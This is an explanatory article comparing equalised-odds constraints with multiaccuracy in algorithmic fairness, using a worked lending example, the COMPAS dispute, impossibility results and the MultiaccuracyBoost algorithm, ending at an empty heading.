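# Multiaccuracy and equalised odds: do fairness constraints harm the groups they protect?

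## Scores, decisions and errors counted by group

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science and statistics that studies predictive models whose results are better for some groups of people than for others. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate who will be arrested again, and hospitals to estimate who has a disease. Because these estimates can affect people's credit, liberty and health, researchers have tried to define mathematically what it means to treat a protected group fairly. A protected group is one, such as a race or a sex, that a fairness rule should safeguard. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and shown that the definitions could not all hold at once.

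One common fairness remedy forces some statistic of the decisions, often an error rate, to be equal across groups. Critics argue that this can leave the protected group worse off. A rival remedy looks for groups whose predictions are wrong and corrects the predictions. To judge between the two, we need to know exactly what each side is counting, which a small lending example can show.

### From a score to a decision

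The model gives each person a score S between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that their outcome Y is 1. In the case of a loan, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would default. The usual way to turn scores into decisions is to set a threshold and give the positive decision, here a loan (D = 1), to everyone whose score is above it.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives where the threshold should lie from the benefits of right decisions and the losses from wrong ones. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender g, a default loses l, and a refusal earns and loses nothing. Lending to a person who will repay with probability r is then worth rg − (1 − r)l on average, which is positive when r is greater than l/(g + l). If gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the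 threshold is 0.8, and the lender turns away many people who would probably have repaid.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each apply for loans. In group A, 500 people have a 0.8 chance of repaying and 500 have a 0.2 chance. In group B, 200 people have a 0.8 chance and 800 have a 0.2 chance. Each person's score equals their chance of repaying, and the lender makes loans to everyone with a score above 0.5. In both groups, therefore, everyone with a score of 0.8 gets a loan and no one with a score of 0.2 does.

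The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. In group A it is (500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.2) / 1,000, or 50%. In group B it is (200 × 0.8 + 800 × 0.2) / 1,000, or 32%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 320 |
| Would default | 500 | 680 |
| Loan, repays | 400 | 160 |
| Loan, defaults | 100 | 40 |
| No loan, would have repaid | 100 | 160 |
| No loan, would have defaulted | 400 | 640 |
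| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | about 6% |
| Share of loans that borrowers repay | 80% | 80% |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome who get the positive decision, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1). It is 400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 320 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who get the positive decision, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0). It is 100 of 500 in group A and 40 of 680 in group B.

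The lender's decisions are equally accurate overall for the two groups, but 80% of the applicants in A who would repay get the loan, compared with 50% in B. The gap arises because half of B's future repayers have a score of 0.2, compared with a fifth of A's, and the lender cannot tell them apart from the many people with that score who would default. The scores contain no error, and the lender did not use a stricter standard for B.

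### Calibration and the parity constraints

The scores in this example have a property that most people who work with risk estimates regard as a minimum. They are calibrated: among people with a score of p, a share p have the outcome. Within each group,

Pr(Y = 1 | S = p) = p.

Among applicants with a score of 0.8, 80% repay in both group A and group B. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that without calibration within each group, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. But calibration alone guarantees little. A lender who gave everyone in A a score of 0.50 and everyone in B a score of 0.32 would have calibrated scores but know nothing about any individual.

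A parity constraint concerns the decisions instead, and requires some statistic of them to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Demographic parity is the simplest:

Pr(D = 1 | A) = Pr(D = 1 | B).

The lender fails it, with loans for 50% of A and 20% of B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity on two grounds. It permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out perfect foresight, since a lender who knew exactly who would repay would lend to 50% of A and 32% of B. They proposed two constraints that look at outcomes as well as decisions. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates,

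Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, B),

and equalised odds adds the matching condition for people with Y = 0, so that false positive rates are equal too. The lender with perfect foresight satisfies both. The lender in the example satisfies neither.

All of these statistics come from the same two-by-two table of decisions against outcomes, and one could write a parity constraint for any other entry or ratio in it. A longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, mentions an unsuccessful 2019 Idaho bill that would have imposed one such constraint, requiring pretrial risk algorithms to have equal error rates across groups.

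### The COMPAS dispute

These distinctions became famous through COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a label of higher risk. The positive decision is unwelcome here, so a false positive is a person with that label whom the police did not arrest again. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had the label. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been wrongly labelled low risk.

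Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this. Among defendants with a higher-risk label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, and they call it predictive parity when the share is equal across groups. In the lending example, the positive predictive value is the share of loans that borrowers repay, which is 80% in both groups.

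*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error in ProPublica's data that put the overall two-year reoffending rate at 45.1%. A simple correction gives 36.2%. The error also distorts predictive values, but it has little effect on false positive and false negative rates, so the main disparity in the original story does not depend on it.

### Why both sides could be right

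Four research teams independently asked whether a better formula could satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe. Jon Kleinberg told ProPublica that his team had initially hoped to fix the problem. ProPublica reported in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that all four teams concluded no such formula exists while rearrest rates differ between the groups being scored.

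The shortest route to the result is an equation from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then in any group, for any decision rule,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This equation follows from the arithmetic of the two-by-two table and assumes nothing about the model. For group A it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = about 6%, as counted above. If new information raised B's true positive rate to A's 80% while borrowers still repaid 80% of loans in both groups, B's false positive rate would be 9.4%, less than half of A's. When PPV and TPR are equal across groups, the false positive rates must differ if the base rates do. In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white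 defendants.

Equalising error rates can widen the gap in predictive value between groups. When Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants, the predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The same label therefore meant a different level of risk depending on race.

Chouldechova's equation concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a counterpart for the scores themselves. They asked for calibration within each group together with two balance conditions: people who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. Their proof can be run on the lending example. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay, 500 in A and 320 in B. Let y be the average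 score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters, and suppose, as balance requires, that both are the same in the two groups. Then

500x + 500y = 500 for group A, and

680x + 320y = 320 for group B.

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 360x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction must therefore be perfect, with every defaulter scoring 0 and every repayer scoring 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many other solutions. The actual scores are far from balanced, since repayers average 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the three conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

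Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues found, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, that calibrated scores can satisfy one of the two error constraints in equalised odds. If no better score is available for the group with the higher error, the best remaining method is to withhold information about the group with the lower error, by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with their group's base rate. In the lending example, repayers in A fall short of a perfect score by 0.32 on average, and repayers in B by 0.50. To equalise the two shortfalls, the lender would have to give everyone in A the group's base rate of 0.50, and the scores would no longer separate A's good risks from its bad ones.

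Calibrated scores also cannot satisfy demographic parity at every threshold, because they must average 0.50 in A and 0.32 in B and so cannot have the same distribution in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of calibration, equal error rates at every threshold, and equal rates of positive decisions at every threshold. They also show that no finite list of such tests can certify a model as fair, because whenever the two groups' data differ at all, some additional test will detect the difference. This standard is severe, and a reader who thinks that some differences between groups are legitimate grounds for a decision need not accept it, whereas the older results hold under any view of fairness.

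The incompatibility has limits. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reviews attempts to get round it, including a 2021 result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar. They require the scores to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the decisions based on those scores, and they give the conditions under which both are possible. By Chouldechova's equation, the decisions then lack predictive parity. The 2026 paper models people as changing their behaviour in response to the decision rule, and constructs cases in which equal error rates and predictive parity hold together. The equation still applies in those cases, so unless prediction is perfect, the groups' base rates must have become equal.

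### Two remedies

A lender cannot correct every fault at once, and parity constraints and multiaccuracy correct different ones. A parity constraint requires the lender to close a gap between groups in some statistic of its decisions, such as the 30-point gap between the true positive rates of A and B, whether or not any score is wrong. Multiaccuracy, which Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) develop in *Multiaccuracy*, instead requires scores to be right on average in every group that a chosen class of tests can pick out. It uses an auditor, a simple learning algorithm, to find the groups where they are not.

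In the lending example, an auditor would find nothing to correct. Suppose instead that the model had scored B's 200 best applicants at 0.4 when their true chance of repaying was 0.8. Nobody in B would get a loan, so B's true positive rate would be zero. An auditor who could identify those 200 people would find that they repay twice as often as their scores imply. Correcting their scores to 0.8 would give loans to 160 people who would repay and 40 who would not. B's true positive rate would rise to 50%, nothing would change for A, and the auditor would have nothing more to correct. A lender bound by equalised odds would still have to close the remaining gap between the groups. With these scores, it could narrow that gap only by lending to people in B who will probably default or refusing people in A who will probably repay.

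## The case for equalising error rates

Defenders of equalised odds accept that the lender would make more mistakes, but argue that its current mistakes fall on the wrong people. The lender in the example refuses 160 people in B who would repay, because it lacks information, not because they are unreliable.

### Who pays for poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues hold that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Under equalised odds, decisions may differ between groups only because outcomes differ. The lender may lend to fewer people in B because fewer of them repay, but it may not use membership of B in place of facts about repayment it failed to collect.

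Their second argument is about what they call the burden of uncertainty. In the example, the groups differ by 18 percentage points in how often their members repay and by 30 points in how often they get a loan. If the lender could predict repayment perfectly, the two gaps would be the same, so the extra 12 points come from its uncertainty. At present the burden falls on applicants in B who would repay, although they can do nothing to improve the lender's model. Hardt and colleagues would shift it to the lender, which can improve the model.

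To see how the incentive works, suppose the lender could replace its score for B with one that let it accept 80% of future repayers and 20% of future defaulters, the same rates as in A. Without a constraint, it would have no reason to pay for the new score. It would make 256 good loans and 136 bad ones in B, instead of 160 and 40, so the surplus of good loans over bad would stay at 120. Under equalised odds the new score would be valuable, because the lender could then use rates of 80% and 20% in both groups, raising its correct decisions from 1,464 out of 2,000 (derived below) to 1,600.

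The incentive matters most for small groups. A lender that maximises profit may decide that learning to classify a small group is not worth the expense, and members who would have repaid then go without loans. Under equalised odds, poor prediction for a small group limits how accurately the lender can classify every other group, so the profit lost by neglecting a group no longer shrinks with its size. This assumes that the lender can get better data.

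Hardt and colleagues estimated how much fairness constraints would cost a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that the lender profits from anyone with more than an 82% chance of avoiding default, and compared lending rules across four racial groups. The most profitable rule sets a separate threshold for each group, at the score where 82% of that group avoid default. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under both the most profitable rule and the single threshold, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than other non-defaulters did.

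Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. A lender that must equalise both error rates has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. In these data, that made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race. Equal opportunity lets the lender keep using its better information about white applicants, but the lender then approves more defaulters in the minority groups.

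Hardt and colleagues treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. They describe two imaginary worlds to show why. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's financial record with their group, which looks like profiling. In the other, wealth alone determines who repays, so the most accurate score is wealth, which differs between the groups. Both worlds have the same statistics for group, score and outcome, so no test that uses only those three things can tell them apart, and the score violates equalised odds in both. Hardt and colleagues also warn that the whole approach depends on reliable records of outcomes.

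### Hellman on belief and action

The law professor Deborah Hellman reaches a similar position from moral philosophy in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She begins with Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, that a high score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. Hellman replies that this property is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what to do. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the evidence.

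In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat turns up in the house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial and find him liable in a civil one, although her belief is the same in both.

Any rule for acting under uncertainty contains a judgement about how to trade one kind of error against the other. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If courts followed Blackstone for white defendants but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, everyone would recognise this as unequal treatment. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group, and uses the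 term "error ratio parity" when the ratios are equal. Equalised odds guarantees this parity, though two groups can also have the same ratio with different error rates. COMPAS lacks it, since false positives were more common than false negatives for Black defendants and less common for white defendants.

Hellman then concedes that the ratios can differ even when a decision-maker weighs the errors identically for everyone, because the ratios also depend on how risk is spread within each group. In the lending example, the lender applies a threshold of 0.5 to all applicants, yet its false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in group A, but 6% and 50% in group B.

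Hellman thinks unequal error rates still give a reason for suspicion when the group with the worse errors has suffered discrimination. The recorded outcomes may be wrong, as when arrests reflect where police patrol. Or they may be accurate but result from an earlier wrong. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children reoffend more often, and that a parole board counts the abuse against them. The board predicts correctly, but it makes the victims of one injustice suffer again because of it, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

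Hellman also answers the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who would judge a criminal-justice algorithm by its effect on a minority as a whole, including potential victims of crime. She imagines an exam that often gives low grades to well-prepared men. Less-prepared men who never took the exam might benefit because they would face weaker competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who took it. This reply persuades a reader who thinks fairness is owed to the people the algorithm scores. But Huq is asking about the welfare of the whole group, and the example does not show that this is the wrong question.

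Hellman's argument supports measuring error rates more strongly than it supports forcing them to be equal. She recommends making predictions more accurate and making errors less harmful, for instance by responding to a high-risk score with support instead of detention.

### From one threshold to several, and to lots

Hardt and colleagues also provide a method for equalising the rates. It is a form of post-processing, meaning it changes a trained model's outputs without retraining the model. To set it up, the lender needs only the scores, groups and outcomes of past applicants.

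Equal opportunity is the easier constraint to meet. Lowering a group's threshold raises its true positive rate, so the lender can find the threshold in each group that produces a given rate, then search for the rate that costs least. If the scores vary continuously, such a threshold always exists.

Equalised odds requires the lender to match both true and false positive rates across groups, and a single threshold per group is usually not enough. As the threshold moves, a group's two rates trace a curve, the ROC curve. Two groups can have the same pair of rates only where their curves meet, and they may not meet at a useful point. The lender can instead randomise by setting two thresholds for a group, lending to everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and drawing lots for those in between. By mixing thresholds this way, the lender can achieve any pair of rates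 beneath the curve. The best pair that all groups can share lies on the edge of the area beneath all their curves, so the group with the poorest predictions sets the limit.

When scores take only a few values, the lender can find the answer with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear conditions. The lending example is small enough to solve by hand. There are four unknowns, the probabilities of a loan for each combination of group and score:

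- u for people in A with a score of 0.8, and v for people in A with a score of 0.2;
- w for people in B with a score of 0.8, and z for people in B with a score of 0.2.

A's 500 repayers include 400 with the high score and 100 with the low one, and its 500 defaulters include 100 and 400. B has 160 and 160 repayers, and 40 and 640 defaulters. Equal true positive rates therefore require

0.8u + 0.2v = 0.5w + 0.5z,

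and equal false positive rates require

0.2u + 0.8v = (40w + 640z)/680.

A loan to someone with a 0.8 chance of repaying adds 0.6 to the expected number of correct decisions, compared with a refusal, and a loan to someone with a 0.2 chance subtracts 0.6. A lender that made no loans at all would be right about the 1,180 defaulters. The quantity to maximise is then

1,180 + 300u − 300v + 120w − 480z.

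The best solution has v = 0 and w = 1, so the lender makes no loans to A's unlikely repayers and lends to all of B's likely ones. The first condition becomes u = 0.625 + 0.625z. Substituting this into the second gives 85 + 85z = 40 + 640z, so z = 45/555, or about 0.081, and u is about 0.676. The lender therefore refuses a random 32% of A's likely repayers and lends to a random 8% of B's unlikely ones.

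| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 500 | 338 | 200 | 265 |
| Loan, repays | 400 | 270 | 160 | 173 |
| Loan, defaults | 100 | 68 | 40 | 92 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 54% | 50% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 13.5% | 6% | 13.5% |
| Share of loans that borrowers repay | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 70% | 80% | 76% |

Most of the adjustment happens in A, where 130 people who would have repaid lose their loans. In B, 13 more repayers get loans, and so do 52 more defaulters, who may or may not be better off. Equal opportunity alone would be harsher still, because its most accurate solution here is to level down by refusing 37.5% of A's likely repayers and changing nothing in B. These results depend on the example's coarse scores and on counting both kinds of error equally. A lender that considered refusing a repayer worse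 than lending to a defaulter would lend more freely in B.

The gap in loans shrinks from 30 points to about 7. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) shows that, under equalised odds, the gap in positive decisions equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 18 × (0.541 − 0.135) = 7.3 points. The multiplier is less than 1 unless prediction is perfect. Equalised odds therefore moves decisions part of the way towards demographic parity, the constraint that Hardt and colleagues reject, and moves them further when predictions are worse.

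### The objection to deciding by lot

Under the solution above, two people in A with the same score of 0.8 can receive different answers because of a random draw. Pleiss and colleagues raised this objection to their own method, which withholds predictions about randomly chosen people. They expected most practitioners to object to this randomness, especially in health care and criminal justice. They found it troubling that no better way exists to combine calibration with even one equal error rate, and suggested that practitioners might do best to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

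Defenders can reply that equal opportunity requires no randomisation when scores vary continuously, so the objection applies mainly to equalised odds and to coarse scores. Designers can also limit how many people are subject to random decisions. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, start from separate thresholds for each group and then choose the randomisation that reverses the fewest decisions. When they imposed demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, each to within about 5 points, the random step changed only about 6% of decisions on the COMPAS data and 3% on a large dataset of American incomes.

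A defender can add that luck already helps decide who gets a loan. Whether one of B's repayers has a score of 0.8 or 0.2 depends partly on what the lender happened to measure, and a lottery at least gives people with equal scores equal chances. This reply is fair for people near the margin but weaker for the 162 people in A who lose their loans, since the lender had good evidence that each would probably repay and needed no lottery without the constraint. Hardt and colleagues themselves say that lenders should resort to post-processing only when they can no longer invest in better features and more data.

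### Constraints during training, and models behind an interface

Designers can also build the constraint into the model from the start. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, describe two common ways. One limits the gap between groups and trains the most accurate model within that limit. The other adds to the training objective a penalty that grows with the gap. Either way, the designer fixes the balance between accuracy and equality before training and must retrain the model to change it. Retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive, whereas post-processing needs only new thresholds.

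It is unsettled whether post-processing or training with the constraint loses less accuracy. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) cite theoretical cases in which post-processing does worse, but also a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt that found it gave better trade-offs on real data. Sakata and Fukuchi still regard post-processing as less efficient. They propose training the model so that later adjustment reduces accuracy less, though they developed and tested this method for demographic parity.

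The loss can be much smaller than in the lending example. Jiang and Dobriban ran Xian and Zhao's method for approximate equalised odds as a comparison. On the COMPAS data, accuracy fell from 68% to 67%, while the gap in true positive rates fell from 27 points to 9 and the gap in false positive rates from 19 to 4. On the income data, with five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. But the gap in predictive value widened, from 7 points to 14 on COMPAS and from 23 to 33 on incomes. When Jiang and Dobriban also constrained predictive value and demographic parity, accuracy dropped to 61% on COMPAS and 69% on incomes. These accuracy figures are averages over everyone, so they don't show which group lost accuracy.

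More recent work extends these methods to large language models whose owners keep the internal workings private. A bank that used such a model to classify applicants could not retrain it under a constraint. It could instruct the model to treat groups equally, but *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) reports that such prompts give inconsistent results. The paper instead uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. To predict who earns more than $50,000, the researchers ask the model about income and then, for each possible answer, which race the person is likely to be. They correct the resulting probabilities against labelled examples, then train a small separate classifier to make the final decision under the constraint. The method worked with three openly available models and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and needed relatively little labelled data.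 *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers decisions with more than two options, and offers one method for use during training and another for use afterwards.

### Using a person's group in the decision

The methods differ in whether they use a person's group when deciding. Hardt and colleagues' thresholds do, as do the randomised rules of Pleiss and colleagues and of Jiang and Dobriban. In the lending example, the lender cannot treat a score of 0.8 differently in A and B unless it knows the applicant's group.

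In the United States this creates a legal problem. Hellman, one of the best-known defenders of comparing error rates, concludes that using a different cut-off score for each race would be unlawful. Although this is the simplest way to equalise error rates across races, she thinks it would count as disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. She argues that the law allows more use of race earlier in the process, when a designer decides which other facts should inform a prediction. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants, and Hellman would let an algorithm count it only for white defendants. This makes scores more accurate and usually brings the error rates closer together, but it does not make them equal.

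Other methods do without the group label when deciding. Xian and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both work this way, and Xian and Zhao offer versions with and without the label. Xian and Zhao's rule shows what takes the label's place. For a person with data x, it selects the decision y with the smallest value of

r(x, y) + Σ g(x, k) w(y, k),

where the sum runs over the groups k. Here r is the expected error of the decision, g is the estimated probability that the person belongs to group k, and w is a weight that a linear program sets so as to close the gap. For equalised odds, each k combines a protected group with an outcome, such as "in B and would repay". The guarantee of equal rates holds only if the estimates g are themselves reliable across groups.

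So the lender no longer asks for an applicant's race, but estimates it from other information and uses the estimate to adjust the decision. It still needs the race of past applicants to set the weights. Hellman's distinction does not clearly settle whether this is lawful. The lender applies one formula to everybody, but an applicant whose data suggest one race can need a higher score than an applicant whose data suggest another. This is close to the separate cut-offs that she rules out.

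## The case for correcting errors in every identifiable group

Multiaccuracy leaves the lender's threshold alone, so it avoids the separate cut-offs that Hellman considers unlawful. It changes scores only where an auditor finds them too high or too low on average. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They see an advantage in not singling out groups by sensitive traits for special treatment, which can be illegal. But an auditor with access to race could still produce corrections that depend on race.

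They were concerned about discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns. Like Hardt and colleagues, they worried that a lender seeking profit would neglect some groups. The lender might give everyone in a poor community the same low score, even if the data are enough to identify the members who would repay.

### What the tests measure

Write f(x) for the score of a person with data x, and y for that person's outcome, 0 or 1. A test c is a function that assigns each person a number between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues call a model multiaccurate for a class of tests C, with tolerance α, if every test c in C satisfies

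|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α,

where E is the average over the population. The simplest test equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The quantity between the bars is then the group's share of the population multiplied by its average error. The lending scores for A and B pass with α = 0. Tests can also be graded. A test that rises steadily with income, for example, detects scores that are too low for the poor and too high for the rich.

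Because the average runs over the whole population, the definition allows larger errors in small groups. If α is 0.01, the scores of a group that makes up 10% of the population can be wrong by 0.10 on average. A group that makes up 1% gets no protection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by averaging within each group and covering only groups above a minimum share of the population, γ. A tolerance of 0.01 then means an average error of at most 0.01 in every group that C covers.

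### Choosing the tests

Ideally C would contain every possible test, but a model could pass them all only by predicting each person's outcome exactly, and a small sample doesn't contain enough information for that. Kim and colleagues therefore choose classes that a simple algorithm can learn, such as decision trees with four levels of yes-or-no questions. Such a tree can pick out people by race, sex and two other facts at once, so C covers many overlapping groups, including some that no law protects.

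Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a reason for limiting corrections to groups that are easy to identify. Suppose somebody points to a set of people who did better than their scores implied. Their scores may have been too low, or they may have been lucky. When predictions are imperfect, anyone can always assemble such a set afterwards by listing the people with low scores who repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require corrections only for groups that a computation of limited complexity could have picked out beforehand from the available data, so the choice of C determines which groups are entitled to a correction.

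A larger class protects more people at a modest price in data. The number of labelled examples that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method needs grows roughly as

log|C| / (α²γ),

where |C| is the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the logarithm. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, since a naive auditor would have to check the groups one by one. With a suitable class, a learning algorithm such as linear regression can find the worst errors without listing every group.

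Correct average scores do not guarantee correct decisions, but Kim and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy limits the error rate in groups whose outcomes follow a simple pattern. Suppose a group makes up a share γ of the population, and some test in C reproduces its members' outcomes with an average discrepancy of τ, measured over the whole population. A multiaccurate model's error rate in that group is then at most 2(α + τ)/γ. With α and τ both 0.005 and a group that makes up 20% of the population, the limit is 10%. The result therefore helps people whom the original model misclassified but a simple rule could have classified correctly. It does little for the repayers in group B with a score of 0.2, because no available test can separate them from defaulters.

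### One correction, and why the corrections end

Suppose a subgroup makes up 10% of the population. The model's scores for its members average 0.30, but 50% of them have the outcome. For the test that picks out this subgroup, the quantity in the definition is 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.02. Its absolute value exceeds a tolerance of 0.01, so the model fails at that tolerance.

The correction adds 0.20 to the score of everyone in the subgroup, so differences between members remain. A person at 0.15 moves to 0.35, and a person at 0.45 moves to 0.65. If the threshold is 0.5, the second person now gets the positive decision.

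A common measure of a model's overall accuracy is its squared error, the average of (f − y)². Adding an amount δ to one person's score lowers that person's squared error by

(f − y)² − (f + δ − y)² = 2δ(y − f) − δ².

In the subgroup, y − f averages δ = 0.20, so the squared error there falls by an average of 2δ² − δ² = δ², or 0.04. Because the subgroup is a tenth of the population, the overall squared error falls by 0.004.

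The same algebra applies to any group. Correcting an average error of δ in a group that makes up a share γ of the population lowers the overall squared error by γδ². If the correction pushes a score below 0 or above 1, the algorithm moves it back to the nearer limit, which brings it closer to the outcome and reduces the error further.

Because groups overlap, one correction can disturb another. Raising women's scores also raises those of women over 60, and lowering the scores of everyone over 60 may then make women's scores too low again. The process still cannot return to an earlier set of scores, because each correction lowers the overall squared error. If every score starts at 0.5, that error starts at 0.25, and it cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 62 corrections that each remove at least 0.004.

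Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a limit of this kind, proportional to 1/(α²γ), that also allows for errors in estimating each group's outcomes from a sample. They credit the algorithm to Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, who published it in 2009 in work on pseudorandomness, the study of when simple tests cannot distinguish an artificial distribution from a real one.

Squared error falls for the subgroup as a whole, but not necessarily for each member. A member whose true chance is 0.30 now has a score of 0.50, which will stay too high unless a finer test in C can separate that person from the others.

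### The MultiaccuracyBoost algorithm

Kim and colleagues adapted this procedure to models that make yes-or-no decisions. Their algorithm, MultiaccuracyBoost, is a post-processing method that needs the original model's scores but no access to its internal workings, so a bank could use it on scores bought from another company. The bank would also need an audit set, a fairly small sample of people whose outcomes it knows. The algorithm has five steps.

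1. Divide people into those whom the original model scores at 0.5 or below and those whom it scores above 0.5. The search will cover the whole population and each of these two parts.
2. Take a fresh batch of audit data. In each of the three sets, train the auditor to predict the current error, f(x) − y, from people's data. The result is a function h(x) that is positive where scores look too high and negative where they look too low.
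3. For each set, calculate the average of h(x)(f(x) − y), which measures how well the auditor has found the errors. Select the set with the highest value.
4. If that value is at most α, stop and return the current model.
5. Otherwise, multiply the odds f/(1 − f) of each person in the selected set by e^(−ηh(x)), where η is a small step size, and go back to step 2.

For example, a score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43. If h is −1 and η is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.65 to 0.71, and the score becomes 0.41. Because the algorithm changes odds, scores stay between 0 and 1.

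The division in the first step helps because a model may wrongly accept some people and wrongly refuse others for different reasons. Each reason alone may be simple enough for the auditor to detect, even when the mixture is not. The division also helps preserve the accuracy of the original decisions.

The proof that the algorithm stops follows the same logic as before, but uses cross-entropy, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. With a suitable step size, each round lowers cross-entropy by at least α²/16. In practice, the algorithm can also run for too many rounds, because a flexible auditor with little data will eventually find patterns that are only noise. The designer therefore has to balance the richness of C against the number of rounds.

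### The do-no-harm theorem

Kim and colleagues prove that MultiaccuracyBoost cannot do unlimited damage to a group that the original model served well. Let S be a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population, and suppose the auditor tests the function that picks out S, and also its negative. Choose any β > 0 and run the algorithm with α ≤ βγ. Then

error in S afterwards ≤ 3 × (error in S before) + 4β,

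where error is the share of people in S whom the model classifies wrongly.

The factor of three arises because errors can cancel in an average. Suppose the model gives a defaulter a score close to 1, which is too high by nearly 1. If the algorithm pushes a repayer's score just below 0.5, that repayer is now wrongly refused, but the score is too low by only about 0.5. Two such errors offset the defaulter's, so the group's average looks right although there are now three mistakes instead of one.

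The theorem guarantees little to any particular group. If a group's error rate was 10% before correction and β is 0.01, the theorem allows a rate of up to 34% afterwards. If the group's original error rate was above a third, the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. Making β small also requires more audit data. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, a β of 0.01 requires α to be at most 0.0005. The amount of audit data in Kim and colleagues' general bound grows roughly as 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies it by about 16.

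Kim and colleagues call the limit very pessimistic and expect little or no harm in practice, so the experiments matter more than the theorem for judging who gains and who loses.

### Tests on faces

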